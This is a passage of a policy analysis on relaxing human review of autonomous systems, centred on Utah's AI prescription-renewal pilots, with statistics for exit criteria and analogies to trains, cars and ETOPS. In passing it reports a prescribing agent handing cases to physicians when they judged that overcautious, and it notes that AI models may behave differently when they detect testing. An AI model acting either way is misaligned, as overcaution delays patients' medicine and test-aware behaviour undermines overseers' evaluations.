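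Accidents on driverless trains have been rare. In 2019 a driverless train in Yokohama went the wrong way and hit a buffer, injuring more than a dozen people. Investigators found that a broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors. The company put drivers back on the trains for almost three months while it fixed the problem. In 2021 a collision on a driverless line in Kuala Lumpur injured more than 200 people, but a member of staff was driving one of the two trains manually. Driverless lines still need safe procedures for when people take over.

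### The dispute over freight crews

Freight railways are much harder to protect than metros. The US network has about 140,000 miles of route and roughly 200,000 level crossings, so platform doors and fences can't keep everyone off the track. The mining company Rio Tinto does run driverless freight trains in Western Australia, but on its own lines through sparsely populated country.

The US dispute is mainly about whether a train needs a conductor as well as an engineer (the driver). The railway certifies both under a programme that the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) reviews. Since the end of 2020, automatic braking has covered the main lines where the law requires it. It can prevent many train-to-train collisions and derailments caused by speeding, but it can't detect a car on a level crossing or repair a broken coupling.

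The FRA has changed its position without getting much better accident data. When it proposed a two-person crew minimum in 2016, it admitted that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were safer or less safe. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, and a federal court overturned the withdrawal in 2021. In April 2024 the FRA adopted a rule that generally required two-person crews, but it included exceptions and let railways seek approval for smaller crews. The agency relied partly on research into how conductors help engineers notice hazards and handle emergencies.

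Unions want to protect jobs and railways want to cut costs, so neither is neutral on crew size. Individual disasters don't settle whether a second crew member makes trains safer. In 2013 an unattended oil train that one person had operated rolled into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. Investigators could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented it. The freight train that derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023 had three people aboard.

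The FRA could get better evidence by approving one-person crews on some routes and keeping two-person crews on comparable ones. As with drones, serious accidents are too rare to give a quick answer, so the agency should also count near misses, measure how long crews take to deal with a breakdown, and use simulators to test emergencies such as a fire or an injured engineer.

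## Medicine: withdrawing physician review in stages

In April 2018 the FDA authorised the first AI system that diagnoses a disease without a doctor interpreting the result. The FDA had a trial designed for the purpose, whereas the railway regulators who argued over crew sizes had little data. Utah has since taken a different route with prescription renewals, starting with a physician who approves every one and planning to reduce that physician's role in stages.

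### IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnosis

IDx-DR is software that checks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes. A clinic staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. No doctor has to look at the photographs first.

The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care clinics. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of eye imaging and received four hours of training. A specialist centre at the University of Wisconsin graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and the researchers treated its grades as correct. They decided in advance that the software had to detect more than mild eye disease in over 85% of the patients who had it, and rule it out in over 82.5% of those who didn't.

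Among the 819 patients with analysable results, the software correctly identified 87.2% of those with the disease and 90.7% of those without it. The first figure narrowly passed the goal of 85%, but its 95% confidence interval began at 81.8%, so the true rate could be below the goal. The software wrongly cleared about one in eight patients with the disease. A specialist sees the patients it refers and can correct a false alarm, but nobody checks the patients it sends home until their next test.

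This trial tested the software alone, on the patients and in the clinics it was meant for, against a standard that didn't depend on whether a doctor agreed with the software. Drone and car regulators had no comparable test. The narrow question helped, as did having an answer that experts could establish from better images. A prescription renewal usually has no such answer, because reasonable physicians differ about when a patient needs another blood test.

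The FDA has since cleared similar systems from other companies, and Medicare pays for the test. In a later randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes, everyone offered the AI exam at their diabetes clinic completed it, compared with 22% of those told to see an eye doctor. The main benefit may therefore be that more people get tested. The developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the system's errors. Eye specialists still treat the patients, but for this one test, FDA authorisation of a product has replaced the need for a licensed person to read the images, in large part because of the evidence.

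### What Utah's agreements permit

The Utah Code allows agreements that let a company use AI despite a state rule that might otherwise prevent it. Doctronic's agreement lets its agent authorise prescription renewals and send them to a pharmacist, and the state's licensing division promises not to treat this as unlicensed practice. If the agent follows the agreed interview, the division also treats it as meeting several of a telehealth provider's duties, such as taking a medical history. The ordinary rules still apply to everything else Doctronic does.

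The agent is exempt from the usual telehealth requirement to create a medical record and make it available to the patient. This exemption deserves more attention than it has received, because a patient's regular doctor could have trouble finding out what the agent asked and what the patient answered.

Doctronic may renew about 190 drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It can't start a treatment or change a dose. The list excludes controlled substances, and the company left out injectable drugs as a precaution, its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare. Utah later removed butalbital, a potentially habit-forming sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can cause dangerous ones in people with certain heart conditions. Their presence on the original list suggests that excluding controlled substances wasn't enough to screen out drugs that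 are unsafe to renew routinely.

Legion Health, a psychiatric care company, has a narrower agreement. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the company's agent may renew prescriptions for maintenance drugs such as common antidepressants, but not for antipsychotics or benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives).

Both agents must hand certain cases to a human. Doctronic's agent must hand over a case if the national prescription database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the patient's answers conflict, or if the case falls outside the guidelines. Legion's must if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. Patients can ask for a human at any point. Pharmacists can also send a renewal back to a physician, and Doctronic has to tell them which renewals come from its AI.

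These rules depend on the agent recognising when they apply. A handover for a mismatched dose is easy to program, but recognising mania in a patient who says she has never felt better is much harder. A missed handover may not show up in the company's figures.

### The three phases

In the second phase, Doctronic's signed agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, after the renewal has gone out. Sampling begins only in the third phase, although Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check on 10% of Doctronic's cases. The table follows the signed agreement and its later amendment for Doctronic, and the state's summary of Legion's agreement for Legion.

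| Phase | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 filled prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests, with agreement above 98% |
| Retrospective review of every decision | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with agreement above 99% |
| Retrospective review of a sample | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month |

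Legion's terms are demanding, allowing its agent at most four disagreements with physicians in the first 250 requests and at most nine in the next 1,000. Doctronic's terms list agreement with physicians as a metric but set no minimum. The office has to approve each move to a lighter phase, so it can still refuse if the results are poor. But without a fixed minimum, the company doesn't know what to plan for and the office is easier to pressure.

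The change to Doctronic's agreement fixed a weakness. Under the original terms, physicians could have stopped approving blood thinner prescriptions in advance after 250 patients, even if most of those patients took drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol. Each group of drugs now advances separately. Doctronic's list sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, and if the groups follow those classes, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list has advanced.

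Drugs in the same group can still differ. The group that contains the blood thinner apixaban also contains aspirin, so if most of its 250 prescriptions were for aspirin, they would show little about how the agent handles apixaban. Even 250 prescriptions for a single drug are too few to reveal a rare but serious error.

### Doctronic's first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months, all from the prior approval phase. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases. According to TechTarget, a physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, about the other 9%. After a second physician looked at the doubtful cases, at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate for 97% of the recommendations.

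The agent passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician without recommending renewal. Physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31% of these. The table converts the percentages into cases per 100 requests.

| Agent's decision | Physicians' judgement | Cases per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First physician agreed | About 66 |
| Recommended renewal | First physician wanted more information, second agreed with the agent | About 4 |
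| Recommended renewal | Neither physician agreed | About 2 |
| Passed the case on | Physician agreed that this was necessary | About 19 |
| Passed the case on | Physician thought it overcautious | About 9 |

The first physician therefore agreed with the agent in about 85% of cases. In most of the disagreements, the agent had been too careful, which delays a patient's medicine but is usually the safer mistake. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the results "very reasonable" and quoted the 97% figure.

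That figure overstates agreement, however, because the second physician apparently saw only the cases where the first had doubts. A second opinion could therefore turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. If second physicians had also reviewed the 91% of cases where the first agreed, they would probably have questioned some of them. The 91% figure is the fairer measure, and it would fall well short of the 98% that Legion has to reach, though even 97% would be too low.

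This doesn't show that 9% of the renewals were wrong, because the physicians wanted more information and did not say that the drug was unsuitable. Physicians also disagree with one another. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the Medical Licensing Board, reports that the reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. That would be good evidence if several physicians had judged the same random selection of cases without seeing the agent's answer, but the published percentages don't show whether they did.

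The physicians also worked for Doctronic, which wants to reach the later phases. They may have been honest, but an employee who is unsure about a case has some reason to agree. The small number of cases also calls for caution.

A more basic problem is that the physicians judged each renewal from what the agent had gathered, so a renewal that was dangerous because of a missing fact could still count as agreement between physician and agent. Access to the patient's health record would expose some of these errors. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered requiring such access in the pilot, and compared it with the information clinicians elsewhere usually have when they renew a prescription. The state's slides list better requirements for health records and continuity of care among the later changes to the pilot.

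The other safety evidence is mildly reassuring. About three months after the launch, the office had heard of no serious incidents, according to a status update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in each disagreement as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the office thought typical users were unlikely to come to harm. It also said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. All of this evidence comes from the period of prior approval, so it reveals little about how the agent would perform alone.

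Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This could help the roughly nine patients in 100 whom the agent delayed unnecessarily. But a less cautious agent may also approve some cases it should have passed to a physician, so the earlier agreement figures wouldn't apply to the new version. Utah should restart the count after any such change. The office said it was in no hurry to make the agent less cautious.

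### The Medical Licensing Board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects and whether the drug still works, and that without it, patients could stay on outdated treatment for years.

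Doctronic described the same task very differently in its proposal to the state, arguing that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, or by going through a standard list of questions. Both descriptions can be accurate, since the board described what a renewal should involve and the company described what often happens in a busy clinic. The difference matters because the agent could easily be safer than a hurried physician but less safe than a careful one. Utah's pilot can't show how the agent compares with physicians' usual practice, because it has no group of patients whose own doctors handle the renewal as usual.

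The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician still approved every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. It also objected that board members had written their letter outside a public meeting. The board only advises the division, so it could not stop the pilot itself.

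The state's main argument was a good reason not to suspend the pilot in April, but it doesn't address the board's concern about the later phases, when the agent would send renewals to pharmacies before any physician had seen them. The state's promise to require consistent safety before those phases begin would be more convincing if Doctronic's agreement specified what result counts as consistent.

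Bressman and colleagues' plan for licensing clinical AI would have been stricter than Utah's agreement, which requires no exam and lets the company, rather than an accredited health system, supply the supervisors. Doctronic's proposal cited a study in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 cases. But the company's founders co-wrote the study, and the cases were urgent-care visits rather than renewals of long-term drugs.

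According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, the American Medical Association also objected, concerned that the system lacks the full clinical context and the accountability to decide on refills independently.

The dispute did improve the board's position. It now has a working group that meets the office regularly and comments on new proposals. In its slides, the state counted about 40 such proposals and asked the board to help assess longer-term models, including one in which the AI itself would complete a "digital residency" and hold something like a physician's licence.

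### The physician's name on the prescription

A licensed physician's name and professional identification number go on every prescription in every phase, but the physician's work changes a great deal. In the earlier example, an agent handles 1,000 renewals a day, and each review takes three minutes.

| Phase | Prescriptions in a physician's name | Prescriptions a physician reads | Physician hours |
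|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | 1,000 | 1,000, before they go out | 50 |
| Retrospective review | 1,000 | 1,000, afterwards | 50 |
| Sampling | 1,000 | 50 to 100, afterwards | 2.5 to 5 |

The saving comes only in the third phase, when physicians may never read 90% or more of the prescriptions that carry their names.

There is precedent for this in the standing orders that physicians sign to let nurses vaccinate anyone who meets certain criteria, without the physician seeing each patient. Utah's office reasons similarly when it says a physician can approve refills through a protocol set for the AI. But a standing order for a vaccine is short enough for the physician to know exactly what it permits. A physician who approves a protocol for an agent that interviews patients about 190 drugs can't know in advance how the agent will judge every case.

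Naming a physician as the prescriber may also do little to protect patients. The licensing division has promised not to discipline a physician who is only the named prescriber, so accountability rests mainly on the risk of a lawsuit. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether the company will bear the responsibility a signing doctor normally has, because courts have hardly considered the question. Utah does forbid the companies to disclaim liability broadly in their terms of use.

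Dividing the responsibility openly would be clearer. The physician could answer for the protocol and the quality of the reviews, which a physician can control, and the company could answer for each decision that no physician read. The name on the prescription would then show whom a pharmacist should call, without suggesting that the physician had considered that patient.

### The October 2026 pilots

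Utah announced three more health care pilots in October 2026, along with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). August AI's agent will renew routine prescriptions, much as Doctronic's does. Expect Fitness will offer women pelvic floor physiotherapy, with an AI that designs each patient's exercises and care plan. ASCO AI in Oncology reported that neither pilot had begun by 8 October.

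Nolla Health's acne pilot goes further than any renewal, because its agent assesses the patient and chooses the first treatment. The pilot therefore limits the agent to preapproved topical treatments and excludes anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the agent's recommendations in real cases. At a 96% agreement rate, about 20 of the 500 patients in the second stage would get a treatment that a clinician would not have chosen. With these drugs, the usual result would be irritated skin or acne that doesn't improve, so this is a sensible place to try an agent that starts treatment.

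The accounts of Nolla's stages also differ. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that one physician approves each prescription in the first stage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ describes stricter terms for this kind of pilot. Two physicians must independently approve every prescription at first, and a company can apply to move to the next stage only after at least 95% agreement across hundreds of cases, with no case in which the agent failed to refuse when it should have. The FAQ covers these pilots in general, so the terms of Nolla's signed agreement, which are binding, may differ.

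The office's description also includes a proper reversion trigger, which Doctronic's agreement lacks. After a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to physician review of every case, without waiting for officials to decide whether the event was serious enough.

### Doctronic after October

Doctronic's 12-month term ended around 24 October 2026. The signed agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, while the office says it may grant up to two. Before the term ended, the office said it had yet to decide on any continuation, and it is unclear whether Doctronic received an extension. If it did not, the waiver has lapsed and the agent can no longer authorise renewals in Utah.

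It is also unclear whether the agent ever sent a renewal without prior approval. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, and the later requirement of 250 prescriptions per drug group would have slowed it further. Widespread descriptions of the programme as autonomous prescribing are therefore premature. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, for example, describes an AI that works without a clinician's real-time involvement. The agreement eventually permits this, but renewals needed prior approval when the pilot began.

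The state had started an independent review of Doctronic's data by the spring, and in October the Utah Department of Commerce announced its partnership with third-party evaluators. No independent results appear to have been published, so the case for moving Doctronic to lighter review still depends on figures from its own physicians. The evaluators could improve on those figures by having outside physicians judge randomly selected cases using the full health record, without knowing what the agent decided.

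### The federal position

The FDA reviewed IDx-DR before any clinic could use it, but has taken almost no part in Utah's pilots. According to Dinsmore, the agency declined to comment on the Doctronic programme, called the matter outside its authority, and has deferred to state frameworks in the past. The Associated Press reported that by July 2026 the agency had signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

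Oddly, an eye test that can only refer patients to a specialist needed a trial with goals fixed in advance, while an agent that can renew a blood thinner needed a state agreement. This is mostly because the FDA regulates medical devices while states regulate medical practice, and Utah has treated the agent as a kind of practitioner. But software that assesses patients and decides on their treatment could well count as a device too, and Utah can't waive federal review.

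Federal law also allows a pharmacy to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law", and the states decide whom to license. This may be why Utah keeps a physician's name on every prescription even after the physician has stopped reading most of them.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the House of Representatives, would remove that obstacle. It would let an AI count as such a practitioner if a state authorises it to prescribe and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it. Utah's pilots meet at most the first condition. The second would bring back scrutiny closer to what IDx-DR received, though the FDA would decide what evidence to ask for. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

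## Setting the exit criteria: measure, comparison and sample size

Legion Health's thresholds for lighter review are agreement with physicians above 98% on 250 requests and then above 99% on the next 1,000. An agent that physicians disagree with 3% of the time would have about a one in eight chance of meeting the first threshold. Nobody has tried the thresholds in practice. Legion had not launched its pilot as of 2 December 2026 but planned to do so by the end of the year, according to Constantin (2026), in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*.

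To write an exit criterion, a regulator has to choose what to measure, what to compare it with, how big a difference matters, how certain to be, who collects the data and what counts as one case.

### Harm, error or agreement

The regulator ultimately cares about harm, but harm is rare and may appear months after a renewal. Errors are more common, and a reviewer can find them sooner. Agreement is the easiest to measure because the company can record it during physicians' ordinary reviews.

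Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, connects errors to harm with a formula. In simplified form it is:

expected harm per case = chance of an error × chance that the error causes harm × average severity

Suppose an agent gets 1% of renewals wrong, and one in 50 of those errors injures a patient. Then one renewal in 5,000 causes an injury. A regulator can check the error rate with a modest sample, but it also needs evidence for the share of errors that cause injury, which depends on the drug and on whether a pharmacist notices the mistake. The formula also leaves out harm that occurs without an error, such as when the agent correctly follows an outdated guideline. Srivastava treats that harm separately.

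### The comparator and the margin

The main comparator is the agent with its operator, as in the three-arm trial described earlier. *READY or Not* (2026) likewise distinguishes an agent's performance from the combined reliability of the agent and its human oversight. Ordinary care is also worth measuring, since an unsupervised agent that is slightly worse than a supervised one may still be better than what patients would otherwise get.

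The regulator should measure the comparator during the trial instead of taking a figure from an old study. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, note that deaths on US roads fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A car that matched the drivers of 1994 would have been well below the 2013 standard.

An average error rate can also hide a shift in who gets hurt. The vehicle safety researcher Phil Koopman (2025) argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that safety involves more than a net failure rate, and one of his concerns is the transfer of risk from some people to others. An agent might make fewer errors overall but more for patients with kidney disease, so the regulator should also set an error limit for each vulnerable group.

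The margin is how much higher the agent's error rate may be without its operator. The regulator can derive it from the cost of review. If a review costs $7.50 and a wrong renewal causes $5,000 of harm on average, a physician has to prevent at least 1.5 errors per 1,000 renewals for review to be worth its cost, so the margin is 0.15 percentage points. If the average harm is only $1,000, the margin is 0.75 points.

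A smaller margin requires a larger trial. Suppose 0.3% of renewals are wrong with or without a physician. To have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that the difference in error rates is within the margin, the trial needs about 16,000 renewals in each arm for the 0.15-point margin and about 660 for the 0.75-point margin.

### Confidence, data and what counts as a case

If the test requires 95% confidence, an agent whose error rate is exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. The car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for vehicle components, according to Kalra and Paddock. That may be enough for a part that will be tested further, but it is too low for the last check before an agent works alone.

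Repeated attempts weaken the protection. An agent at the limit has about a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, so the regulator should limit the number of attempts. It should also require fresh cases for each one, because a company can adjust its agent to do well on cases it has already seen.

The company should not be the only source of data. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires it to report any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware". If a patient has a bleed and goes to a hospital that never contacts Doctronic, the company has no duty to report it. A regulator could instead draw its own random sample from the agent's logs, have outside physicians judge it, and check hospital records to see what happened to the patients.

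Counting cases is harder than it sounds. Legion's thresholds count requests, while Doctronic's first threshold originally counted patients and later counted filled prescriptions. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If the agent misunderstands a patient's kidney disease, it may get all three renewals wrong, so they provide less evidence than three renewals for different people. Statisticians adjust for this with

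effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the number of prescriptions, m the average number per patient and r how strongly results for the same patient are correlated, from 0 to 1. With 2.5 prescriptions per patient and a correlation of 0.5, 250 prescriptions are worth only about 143 independent ones. It is simpler to count each patient once.

The regulator also has to specify which decisions count. Physicians agreed with Doctronic's agent more often when it recommended a renewal than when it passed a case on, so a company could improve its score by leaving those cases out.

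### The rule of three

A company may report that its agent has handled 250 cases without harming anybody. To see what this proves, let p be the true harm rate. If the cases are independent, the chance that one case causes no harm is 1 − p, and the chance that n cases all cause no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

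(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a new procedure. The paper credits the formula to Hanley. The rule works well for more than about 30 cases.

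For 250 cases the limit is 3/250, or 1.2%. The clean record therefore rules out only harm rates above 1.2%. An agent that harmed one patient in 100 would have about an 8% chance of harming no one in 250 cases.

| Harm rate to exclude | Clean cases needed | Time at 1,000 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days |
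| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | More than 8 years |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the exact figure in the first row as 299. The times do not include the follow-up needed to confirm that nobody came to harm. The 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 if one harm occurs and 6.3 if two occur, so the company then needs many more cases to rule out the same rate.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. A car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by February 2026, which would not be enough even with no deaths.

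Showing that a car is better than human drivers is harder still. If its true death rate were 20% lower, a company would need about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of proving it, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the car matches the human rate. The regulator can therefore get an answer years earlier by measuring injuries, although a car could cause few injuries and still have an unusually high death rate.

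Some statisticians object to relying on the upper limit alone. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using all available information, and warns that deliberately cautious limits can backfire in later calculations. For example, if nine groups of drugs each have 250 clean cases, the upper limit is 1.2% for each group but 0.13% for the average rate across all 2,250 cases. Using both figures is sensible, since the average is a poor guide to one unusually dangerous drug. Evidence from similar agents could also reduce the number of cases needed, but the regulator should decide its weight before the results arrive, because the company has an interest in choosing favourable evidence.

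### What Legion's thresholds would show

The thresholds allow Legion's agent four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance of exactly k disagreements in 250 requests is

C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose which k requests they are. Adding the results for zero to four disagreements gives the chance of passing.

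| Disagreements | True agreement 99% | True agreement 98% | True agreement 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.205 | 0.033 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.257 | 0.083 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.215 | 0.140 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 0.134 | 0.177 | 0.072 |
| Chance of passing | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.13 |

An agent that passes with exactly four disagreements has an observed disagreement rate of 1.6%. The 95% upper limit is the true disagreement rate at which four or fewer disagreements would have only a 5% chance of occurring, which is about 3.6%. The same calculation for nine disagreements in 1,000 gives about 1.6%. Legion could therefore meet both thresholds without showing, at 95% confidence, that true agreement exceeds 98% in the first stage or 99% in the second.

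*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for agents that modify themselves, requiring the confidence limit and not just the average to clear the threshold. If Utah applied this rule to the 98% threshold with a sample of 250 requests, it could allow only one disagreement, and an agent with 99% true agreement would fail about 71% of the time. A larger sample, which is safer for patients, would also be fairer to good agents. With 1,000 requests, Utah could allow 12 disagreements, and the same agent would fail about 21% of the time.

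Legion's looser rule is defensible for the first stage, because physicians would still read every decision afterwards. The second stage is also harder to pass. An agent with 98% true agreement has about a 0.5% chance of passing it, and one with 99% has a 46% chance. To be fairly sure of passing both stages, an agent needs true agreement of about 99.5%.

### Why agreement is a weak measure

Physicians may not agree with each other 99.5% of the time. Suppose two careful physicians agree on 95% of renewals. An agent as good as either of them would also agree with a physician about 95% of the time, and would have less than a 1% chance of four or fewer disagreements in 250. Good agents therefore fail a target set above the physicians' agreement rate, unless the reviewers stop checking the agent's decisions properly.

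A reviewer who approves everything produces 100% agreement. If reviewers would agree with an agent on 95% of cases after reading them all, but read only one in five and approve the rest unread, measured agreement would be 99%.

An agreement rate also counts every disagreement equally, however serious. An agent could agree with physicians in 99.5% of cases and make fatal errors in the rest. In its June 2026 letter, the American College of Physicians asked for independent evidence on whether the agent misses clinically significant problems and wrongly approves or refuses renewals, along with reports of adverse events and near misses.

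Two outside physicians could judge a random sample of cases without seeing the agent's decisions. The regulator could then check whether the agent agrees with the physicians as often as they agree with each other. This costs more than ordinary review, but a few hundred cases would be enough to detect a large difference.

They should also grade how dangerous each error is, as Doctronic does for its disagreements. Severe errors need a separate limit, because if a regulator only added up the grades, a company could offset a severe error by avoiding enough minor ones, even if each severe error counted as 100 minor ones.

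Planted errors show how much to trust the reviewers. If reviewers reject 70% of planted errors and find real errors in 1% of renewals, the true error rate is probably about 1.4%, assuming the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If they reject only 20% of them, the regulator can learn very little from the agreement rate.

Even careful reviewers can miss a fact that nobody recorded, so the regulator should also track patient outcomes. People who take blood thinners sometimes bleed even when the prescription is right, so the researchers would have to compare the bleeding rate among the agent's patients with the rate among similar patients whose own doctors renewed the drug.

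### Rare disasters and shared faults

The rule of three requires independent cases and a constant probability of harm, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes. AI agents can violate both conditions. If 1,000 agents use the same drug database, one bad update could make thousands of renewals wrong on the same day, even if the agents' record before the update was clean.

For a shared fault like this, the number of days matters more than the number of renewals. At 1,000 renewals a day, 30,000 clean renewals cover only 30 days, so the upper limit on the chance of a shared fault is 3/30, or 10% a day. Even three clean years would rule out only shared faults that happen more than once a year on average.

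A shared fault can also defeat several safeguards at once. Suppose a software check and a pharmacist each miss 1% of dangerous orders. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss one dangerous order in 10,000. But if both rely on the same incomplete patient record, they could miss the same orders, as many as one in 100. A regulator should test safeguards together before multiplying their error rates.

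*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) points out that no amount of sampling can limit the expected harm from unseen failures if an event too rare to detect can cause unlimited harm. The regulator therefore also has to directly limit how much harm an agent can cause.

A cap on exposure, such as the bank's daily limit on a purchasing agent's payments, does this. A cap might also restrict how many patients a whole fleet of agents serves, or how long the agents can run before somebody checks the results.

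Stress tests deliberately look for rare failures. The company could give a prescription agent conflicting records or an outdated drug database, or run a trading agent through a replay of a market crash. AI models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so the test cases should look as much like ordinary work as possible. A good result is evidence only about the situations the testers thought to include.

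Near misses provide earlier warning than disasters because they are more common, as with Waymo's cars on California freeways. But the ratio of near misses to deaths can change. For example, a company could halve its near misses by preventing the kinds that were unlikely to kill anyone, which would hardly change its risk of a fatal accident.

### How airliners earned longer routes

Airlines have combined caps with measured reliability for decades. US rules ordinarily keep a twin-engine airliner within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, at its one-engine speed, in case an engine fails. Airlines can get permission to fly farther under a programme called ETOPS. FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes how the limit rose to 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. In 2000 the agency allowed 207 minutes in the North Pacific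 when weather or airport conditions ruled out a normal 180-minute flight.

Under the usual method in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, the worldwide fleet of a given aircraft-engine combination must first accumulate 250,000 engine-hours. The permitted distance then depends on how often engines shut down in flight.

| Maximum time from an airport | Engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|
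| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 or fewer |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 or fewer |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 or fewer |

The manufacturer generally has to find and correct the cause of each shutdown, unless the fleet is already reliable enough. Under the 1988 guidance, an aircraft approved for 120 minutes could qualify for 180 after a year of service. The FAA keeps monitoring the shutdown rate and can withdraw the approval.

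This works largely because the FAA counts single engine failures, which are common enough to measure. At 0.02 per 1,000 hours, an engine shuts down about once every 50,000 hours. If failures are independent, the chance that one engine of a twin fails in a given hour and the other fails during a three-hour diversion is

(2 / 50,000) × (3 / 50,000) = 2.4 in a billion

Ruling out a higher rate by counting double engine failures would take more than a billion flight hours without one. But bad fuel or a mechanic's mistake could stop both engines, so the calculation isn't enough by itself. The FAA also limits maintenance work on both engines during the same visit.

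A sample of 250,000 engine-hours is smaller than it looks. At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, it would include only five shutdowns, and the 95% upper limit on the true rate would be about 0.04. The FAA therefore relies on corrections and continued monitoring as well as the initial count. Twin-engine ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. This doesn't prove that the programme caused the improvement, since engines were getting better anyway.

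Manufacturers can also qualify a new aircraft through design work and extensive testing instead of long service, a route the FAA introduced with the Boeing 777. Like the design-based exit for reactors, this would be hard to apply to an AI agent.

A regulator could widen an agent's permission in steps, as ETOPS did for twin-engine planes, though ETOPS didn't remove the pilots. Doctronic may renew drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, so Utah could allow only 30-day renewals at first, which would limit how long a patient takes the wrong drug before the next check. Another difference from ETOPS is that engines of the same model change less than AI agents do. Srivastava proposes that an update to an agent should cancel only the evidence it affects. That is reasonable for a new pharmacy address list, but a new language model could affect almost everything the agent does.

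### Model exit clauses

The table applies these choices to three hypothetical agents. Each clause uses 95% confidence and ends only prior approval.

| | Trading agent | Prescription renewal agent | Power-line switching agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval that would end | A registered person approves each change of strategy | A physician approves each renewal of a particular drug | A certified operator approves each plan to reroute power |
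| One case | A change of strategy | A patient's first renewal | A complete plan, with no repair crew on the lines |
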